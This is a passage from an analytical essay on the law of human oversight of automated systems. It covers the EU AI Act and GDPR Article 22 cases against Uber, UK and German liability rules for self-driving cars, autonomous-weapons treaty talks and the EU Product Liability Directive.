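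*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create certain serious risks, they must report this and suspend its use. These duties fall on the organisation rather than the individual operator, which partly answers the control paradox. An employer that gives a reviewer 1.2 seconds per case would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

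Dividing the duties can also create a gap. A provider may leave some oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and the deployer may organise its own staff. If the provider assumed ten minutes per case and the deployer allows only one, each can blame the other. The provider's instructions would help to settle the dispute only if they specified the time.

None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. An amendment adopted in 2026 postponed both dates, partly because technical standards were late. Under the law, a company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, and it covered quality management,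 so companies had none for human oversight.

Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding and cover only which systems count as high-risk, with guidance on how to meet the requirements to follow. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that, under the draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", so an employer cannot escape the rules by having a manager approve the program's ranking of applicants.

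A separate exemption covers some systems that do only limited tasks, such as preparing files for a human assessment. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that this exemption may be narrower than many providers expect.

### How a regulator could show a breach

Proving that an operator could not use a stop button effectively is harder than proving that the button is missing. The Act does not set a test, but the experiments and records suggest what a regulator could look for.

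| Duty | Weak evidence of compliance | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators understand the system | They attended a course | They can predict where it will fail |
| Operators are aware of automation bias | The screen displays a warning | They reject most planted errors |
| Operators have authority | A chart names them as reviewers | Managers let their overrides stand |
| Operators can stop the system | It has a stop button | They bring it to a safe state before harm occurs |

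Many organisations seem to rely on weak evidence of human oversight. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisation chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight, but not whether that person had time to read the file.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's confident recommendation. Six months later, could the hospital show what the clinician saw, how confident the AI appeared and which model version was running? The same questions apply to a clinician who accepted a bad recommendation.

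Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if someone complains later than that. The logs may also record only what the system did, in which case the organisation would have to record separately whether a reviewer opened the document that exposed an error.

Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it, and describe how they will oversee it. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for this purpose (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A regulator could then compare what a deployer promised in writing with what its staff actually do. A deployer that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

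### Decisions without a human under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

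Human intervention at that stage usually corrects the decision rather than overriding it, because the decision has already taken effect. A later correction may be enough for someone refused a phone contract, but it is much less useful to a driver who cannot earn anything until someone answers an email.

The word "solely" also gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer, since Article 22 no longer applies once a person has really taken part. To prevent this, guidelines from Europe's data protection regulators require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it does not count.

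Courts have applied this test to ride-hailing platforms. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam considered a case against Ola, whose software fined drivers for rides it classified as invalid. EU Law Analysis (2021) reports that the court found these penalties significant enough to fall under the rules on automated decisions. Ola had to tell the drivers the main criteria for the decision and how those criteria affected it, so that the drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful.

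The same court was more lenient with Uber, which had deactivated drivers it accused of fraud. Uber said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and the court accepted that the decisions were not solely automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. So a company that relies on human review may have to prove what its reviewers did, not just that it had them.

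The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that banks used when deciding on loans, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Like Douer and Meyer's measure of the operator's share, this test cannot distinguish a bank whose staff accept the score passively from one that follows it because it is very good.

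### The 2026 Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed the largest penalty for automated decisions, fining Uber €824,990,000 for a much simpler failure. Software had blocked drivers' accounts, temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention".

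More than 170 French drivers had complained about Uber through a human rights organisation. The automated blocking of drivers lasted from 2018 to 2022 and has since stopped, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations and said it would appeal, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

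If the authority's findings are upheld on appeal, they will confirm that a company cannot leave such decisions entirely to software, but they will not settle how much human involvement is enough. The authority's deputy chair said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first, which a person could do by looking at each one for a second and approving it. The authority's 2025 draft guidance is stricter. PPC Land reports that it requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use that power when a case warrants it.

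Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a Dutch court document on a pending claim, sets out a foundation's argument that Uber also breaks Article 22 when software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver gets it. A person could take several days to review a permanent deactivation, but nobody could review every ride offer while a passenger waits, so a right to prior human review would mean either much slower rides or a different way of allocating them. People could still examine the allocation rules and look for unfair patterns afterwards.

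In November 2025 the Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. According to PPC Land, a company could then automate a decision even if a human could have made the same one.

### The United Kingdom's rule

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22 in British law with rules that permit most significant automated decisions, provided that people receive information about them, can respond to and contest them, and can obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

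The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also specify by regulation whether a particular kind of involvement counts as meaningful. That power could make the test more precise, but it could also let a minister approve a form of review that works badly.

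Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined the issue in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

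The committee's standard of independence is demanding, because a reviewer who sees the machine's answer first may find it hard to set aside. For this reason, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people decide before seeing the answer. The committee also recommended prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The government has not turned these proposals into law.

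### Assumptions that the laws can hide

A legal duty can look adequate because lawmakers assume that the rest of the arrangement works. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, described several such assumptions in its 2025 paper:

| False assumption | What can happen instead |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the expected conditions | A self-driving car meets missing or damaged road markings |
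| It will hand over unusual cases | It does not recognise that a case is unusual |
| It does not influence human judgement | A wrong suggestion leads an expert to the wrong answer |
| A decision is not automated if a human supervises it | The human accepts whatever the system recommends |
| The operator has authority to decide | The operator fears the consequences of disagreeing |
| People and machines work better together | They combine human slowness with the machine's inflexibility |

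The third assumption failed in a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The fifth assumption failed in England in 2020, when the exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

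The EDPS proposes that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and arrange effective oversight accordingly. This would remove much of the advantage of employing a token reviewer. However, the EDPS paper offers practical advice and does not interpret the law, so a court need not follow it.

### Weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 it called for international law to require such control over each attack. It later listed what control would need: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, the chance for people to judge and intervene in time, and accountability.

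The United States uses a different standard. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that the people who command and operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. American officials have explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander may therefore exercise judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon, even if nobody can stop a particular attack.

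This is close to Roorda's view that a proper targeting procedure is enough, and it has the same weakness, because circumstances can change after the commander decides. But the directive does require realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching a weapon on and off. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against very fast attacks can be exempt from that review, although operators have the least time to override them.

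The directive is also an internal policy, which the department can revise. Countries that want rules binding on every army have pursued them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. Its Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead, JURIST reports, states gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The states will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted.

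The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states seeking a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

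Russia's argument is partly right. The laws of war already prohibit attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. But they do not specify how much a commander must understand about a weapon that picks its own targets, or how long an operator must have to intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was subject to those laws, which did nothing to correct the false label on the crew's screen. Supporters of a treaty argue that lawmakers did not design the existing rules for automated targeting.

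The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots said the decision was diluted and delays prohibitions. Both sides have a point. The experts can now write rules, but the states that opposed a binding treaty can still refuse to adopt one in 2028.

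### Do these duties legitimise what nobody can supervise?

The main objection to all these laws, made by Green, is that requiring a human reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable. A privacy specialist in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". A weapons treaty could have the same effect if it approved any weapon with an operator nearby.

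This is a strong objection to any duty that an organisation can meet just by assigning a person to oversee the system, but it is weaker if the law requires results. Legislators could require reviewers to catch a set share of planted errors, or operators to bring a machine to a safe state before a simulated harm occurs. Traffic law already has a similar numerical requirement. UN Regulation No. 157 sets how long an automated car must wait for its driver to take over before it begins to stop.

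Tests that use planted errors have limits too. Somebody has to choose the pass mark, and companies may train reviewers to spot the planted errors rather than real ones. Testing whether reviewers catch unfair decisions is harder than testing whether they catch fraudulent payments. An army is also unlikely to let a rival's inspectors watch its operators at work. Even so, an imperfect test with a published pass mark would show more about whether reviewers catch errors than an organisation chart does.

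The law could then ban a system that fails. Article 14 arguably does this already, because it requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, its provider cannot meet that requirement. But the ban is not explicit, so a regulator would have to be willing to read the article that way.

The AI Act also bans some practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring and the untargeted collection of facial images. These bans depend on what the systems do, not on whether an operator passes a test. The Red Cross has proposed something closer to such a test for weapons. Since 2021, it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

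A ban on every system that operators cannot supervise in real time would go too far. Nobody can supervise anti-lock brakes, and removing them would make cars more dangerous. When operators fail the test, the law should first stop the organisation from counting them as a safeguard. The organisation would then have to show that the system is safe enough without them, or the system would be banned.

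An operator who cannot prevent errors may still be worth keeping for another purpose. Crick cites Crootof and colleagues, who point out that people in automated systems can also be there to justify decisions, to be accountable for them or to slow the process down. An official who hears appeals can help someone the software treated wrongly, even though the official could not have stopped the original decision. The law should state which job the person has, because the number of errors caught would be the wrong test for someone who hears appeals.

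Testing before use would also protect people sooner than penalties do. The Dutch authority says Uber's automated deactivations began in 2018, and it imposed the fine eight years later.

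## Laws that move liability away from the operator

When the overtaking car hits the motorcyclist, the driver may face a criminal charge and a claim for compensation. A driver who is also hurt may have trouble getting compensated. A law can solve one of these problems without solving the others, so a driver who is safe from prosecution may still have to pay compensation.

### Immunity in the United Kingdom

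Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge", for the person in the driving seat. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. To be authorised, the car must be able to travel safely and legally with nobody watching it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention".

A Level 2 car cannot meet this condition because its driver has to watch the road, so the driver in the example would have no immunity. A court would judge them as an ordinary driver, though they could still argue that even a careful driver would have braked too late.

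If the government had authorised the same car to drive itself on that road, the result would depend on what the driver did.

| What happens | Does the driver have immunity? |
|---|---|
| The car hits the motorcyclist while driving itself | Yes |
| The driver grabs the wheel at the last moment but cannot prevent the collision | Yes, unless careless driving after that point helped to cause it |
| The driver does not respond to a takeover request in the time allowed, and the car then hits the motorcyclist | No, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response, as its authorisation required |
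| The driver has tampered with the car so that it will drive itself outside its authorised area | No |

The protection for drivers who grab the wheel is relevant to the control paradox because, without it, a driver who saw the danger might face a greater risk of prosecution for trying to save the motorcyclist than for doing nothing.

The Act does not specify how long a driver has to respond to a takeover request, or transition demand. Regulations must make the period long enough for the driver to prepare and take control, and the UK government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, asks whether to set a minimum. The driver's immunity ends when the period ends, so if a driver needs twelve seconds to make sense of a busy junction but gets only eight, the driver becomes responsible four seconds before gaining effective control.

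The call for evidence also lists duties that the user-in-charge keeps. They must stay awake, sober and in the driving seat, and must have a driving licence. They may watch a film on the car's built-in screen but may not use a mobile phone. The Act adds an offence of using self-driving if it should have been obvious when they switched it on that the car was in a dangerous state. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Defendants who claim immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time, so they may depend on the car's records.

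The immunity covers crimes but not compensation. A separate 2018 law requires the insurer of an automated car that causes a crash while driving itself to compensate the victims, who may include the person in the driving seat. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but the motorcyclist would not have to wait for the two companies to resolve a dispute about the software.

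The immunity was not yet in force in June 2026, and the government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. According to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, consultation on a draft ran until September. The UK government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed regulations.

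Permits for driverless passenger services have been available since May 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that London's first service did not use one. Wayve runs the cars on Uber under private hire licences, which legally require a human driver.

### Drivers, keepers and supervisors in Germany

Germany changed its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers of highly automated cars look away from the road. Under the text in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g I. Verkehrsvorschriften*, whoever switches on the system is still the driver. They must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system asks them to or when obvious circumstances show that the conditions for using it no longer exist.

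The federal government reviewed these rules in its *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021). According to the report, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which depends on the circumstances of each case. The report also confirms that looking away can still be negligent in a car that has only an assistance system. The change would therefore not help the driver of the overtaking car.

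Even in a Level 3 car, a German driver has less protection than a British user-in-charge would have. If the car swerved at the motorcyclist without a takeover request, the British user-in-charge could not commit a driving offence by failing to notice. The German driver might have to argue that there was no obvious sign that the system was no longer fit to use. That argument should be easy to make if the swerve lasted two seconds, but harder if the car had been weaving for a minute.

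German law makes it easier for the motorcyclist to get compensation. A vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable and must pay for harm the vehicle causes even if nobody was at fault. According to the law firm Ashurst, the automated driving rules changed neither this liability nor the driver's liability for fault. The motorcyclist can claim from the keeper of a Level 2 car without showing that the driver could have braked in time, and the keeper's compulsory insurance normally pays.

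A driver who owns the car is also its keeper, so strict liability moves the cost to an insurer but not to the manufacturer. It still helps with the control paradox, because the motorcyclist can get compensation without anyone having to find the driver careless. However, the law presumes that the driver was at fault until the driver proves otherwise, and a prosecutor can still charge the driver with negligent injury. The keeper's strict liability also does not cover an injured driver, according to an outline from the University of Augsburg. A driver whose car swerves into a tree would have to rely on their own insurance or sue the manufacturer.

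A further law, passed in 2021, allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under "technical supervision". A human supervisor can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre that it proposes. According to the Bundesregierung's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*, the supervisor does not steer the vehicle remotely. The vehicle must be able to reach a fallback state by itself, so the law does not rely on the supervisor to brake for a hazard.

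If such a vehicle failed without asking its supervisor to respond, the supervisor would probably not be at fault, but the keeper would still have to pay. The keeper must also store records of the vehicle's position, its software and each manoeuvre the supervisor approved, according to the Library of Congress (2021). These records could help a supervisor who had only a moment to decide, and would be more useful if they also showed what the supervisor could see. A transport company can organise all this, but few private motorists could.

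### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes it easier for injured people to claim compensation from manufacturers. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

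The directive counts software as a product, whether a company sells it inside a car or separately. A manufacturer that controls a car's updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The motorcyclist's main difficulty would be finding out why the car swerved, because the manufacturer has the data. Under the directive, claimants who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask a court to order disclosure. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the car was defective in any of these cases:

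- The manufacturer fails to disclose the relevant evidence.
- The car breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction causes the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Steering into a visible motorcyclist looks like an obvious malfunction, but the manufacturer could reply that a Level 2 system can miss things and still work as its manual describes. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the motorcyclist may need to show only that a defect was likely. The manufacturer can challenge every presumption. In most member states, it can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

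Under the directive, the driver's failure to brake does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the motorcyclist. However, if the driver was also injured, a court can reduce or refuse the driver's compensation because of that failure. Even then, the manufacturer may find it hard to blame the driver's inattention alone, because the directive's recitals treat foreseeable lapses of concentration as part of the use for which a product should be safe.

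None of this releases the driver from liability under national traffic law. The motorcyclist can claim against both the driver and the manufacturer, and the manufacturer may then seek a contribution from the driver if national law allows it. The directive does not affect prosecutions either. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, found that the EU's plans for adapting the law to automation did not include criminal liability.

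The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it would not compensate someone who lost a loan or a job because a reviewer approved a program's mistake. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier, including claims against organisations that use AI. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with these other losses must rely on national law and on whatever rights they have under data protection or discrimination rules.

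### Deciding when fault passes to the human

In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the law professor William Widen and the safety specialist Philip Koopman propose rules for American states that would apply to the driving rather than the car's design. The law would treat the automation as a "Computer Driver", and a court could find it negligent whenever it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person would have in similar circumstances.

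The overtaking car would almost certainly fail this test, since an attentive person would not steer into a motorcyclist in plain view. The motorcyclist would not have to prove that a better design existed when the manufacturer built the car, which is a central dispute in Tesla's appeal against the *Benavides* verdict. Courts do not excuse a careless human driver for having an excellent record, and it is hard to see why a manufacturer should escape liability because its car is safer than human drivers on average.

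The driver might still share the fault. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman (2023) want a statute to set clear limits on when a court can find that a person's own negligence contributed to a crash. Without those limits, they warn, the complexity of shared driving could give the manufacturer an "overbroad liability shield". For cars that a person supervises, Widen and Koopman call for effective monitoring of the driver, who should have to intervene only when they could reasonably be expected to know that they need to.

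A rule based on what a driver could "reasonably" have known would protect one who mistook the swerve for an ordinary return to the lane, but not one who was reading messages. However, a jury would often decide what was reasonable, and participants in the blame experiments barely reduced the blame they gave drivers who were unable to respond. Immunity for a fixed period after a takeover request would protect drivers more reliably, but not in a silent failure, when the system makes no request.

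*Humans in the Loop* (Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, 2023) argues that the law should regulate the person and the machine as one system and give the person the conditions they need to succeed in their particular role.

A regulator who followed this advice would ask what the driver is for while the car overtakes. If the driver is there to correct errors, the manufacturer should have to show that drivers can do so in the time available. If the driver is there only so that somebody is liable, an insurer or the manufacturer could take on the liability instead, and nobody would have to watch the road.

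### Promises by carmakers

Some manufacturers have offered to accept liability. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz has said it accepts responsibility for crashes caused by a fault in Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, but that drivers who neglect their duties can still be liable. At its launch in Germany, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways, in suitable conditions and at up to 60 km/h. In 2025 BYD promised customers in China that it would cover losses from its automated parking.

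None of these promises would help the driver of a Level 2 car on a country road. They apply to situations the manufacturer chose because its system handles them well, such as slow motorway traffic and parking. A company's promise to pay also cannot stop a prosecutor from charging the driver, and a statement to the press protects the driver less than a term in the sales contract.

### Care, cost and labels

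Drivers with immunity may take less care. This should matter little in a car that is safe without supervision, and the British rules still punish people who tamper with the car or ignore a takeover request. The risk is a good reason not to give Level 2 drivers complete immunity, because their attention still prevents crashes, as it did for most drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiment. But the threat of punishment cannot make someone respond faster than a careful person could, so the law can hold drivers responsible for picking up a phone without also blaming them for failing to correct a swerve that no careful driver would have caught.

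Manufacturers may respond to greater liability by delaying systems that would save lives, although they could recover the cost through higher prices. Suppose 100,000 conventional cars cause ten serious injuries a year, each costing €1 million, and automation would reduce this to four. Drivers' insurers now pay €100 per car each year. If the manufacturer had to pay for the remaining injuries, it would need to add only €40 to the price of each car for each year it covered, and insurance premiums could fall by more than that. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?*, expects manufacturers to bear a larger share of crash costs, but hopes the total will be much smaller.

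The result changes if a crash costs a manufacturer more than it would cost a driver. At €3 million per injury, the manufacturer would have to add €120 to the price of each car, making the safer car look more expensive than the dangerous one. High punitive damages could have this effect in the United States. The objection therefore applies more strongly to unpredictable awards than to strict liability itself. Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020), in *Grounding the case for a European approach*, argue that liability rules affect companies' choices about which kinds of automation to develop, and that existing European rules were already delaying innovation. They propose naming a single responsible party in advance, so that party could estimate its costs and insure against them.

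Manufacturers can also avoid the new rules by selling a capable system as "assistance". The British immunity applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, so a company that never seeks authorisation leaves responsibility with the driver. The law then requires drivers to watch the road constantly, even though the system may be good enough that they stop paying attention.

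Marketing rules deal with part of this problem. According to Simmons & Simmons, from 7 January 2027 companies may not market cars to British users with terms such as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised the cars as able to drive themselves. Using other wording that misleads users is a separate offence. Salisbury (2026), in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe*, reports that Tesla has renamed its Full Self-Driving system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

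The new name is more accurate and may lead some drivers to pay closer attention. It may also make them easier to blame, because a driver who bought "assisted driving" can hardly claim to have expected the car to drive itself. Rules offer better protection if they apply whatever the manufacturer calls the system. The Product Liability Directive and the Computer Driver proposal both contain such rules for the motorcyclist's claim. To protect the driver from prosecution as well, the law would have to require courts to consider whether a careful person could have caught the error, even in a car with an "assistance" label.
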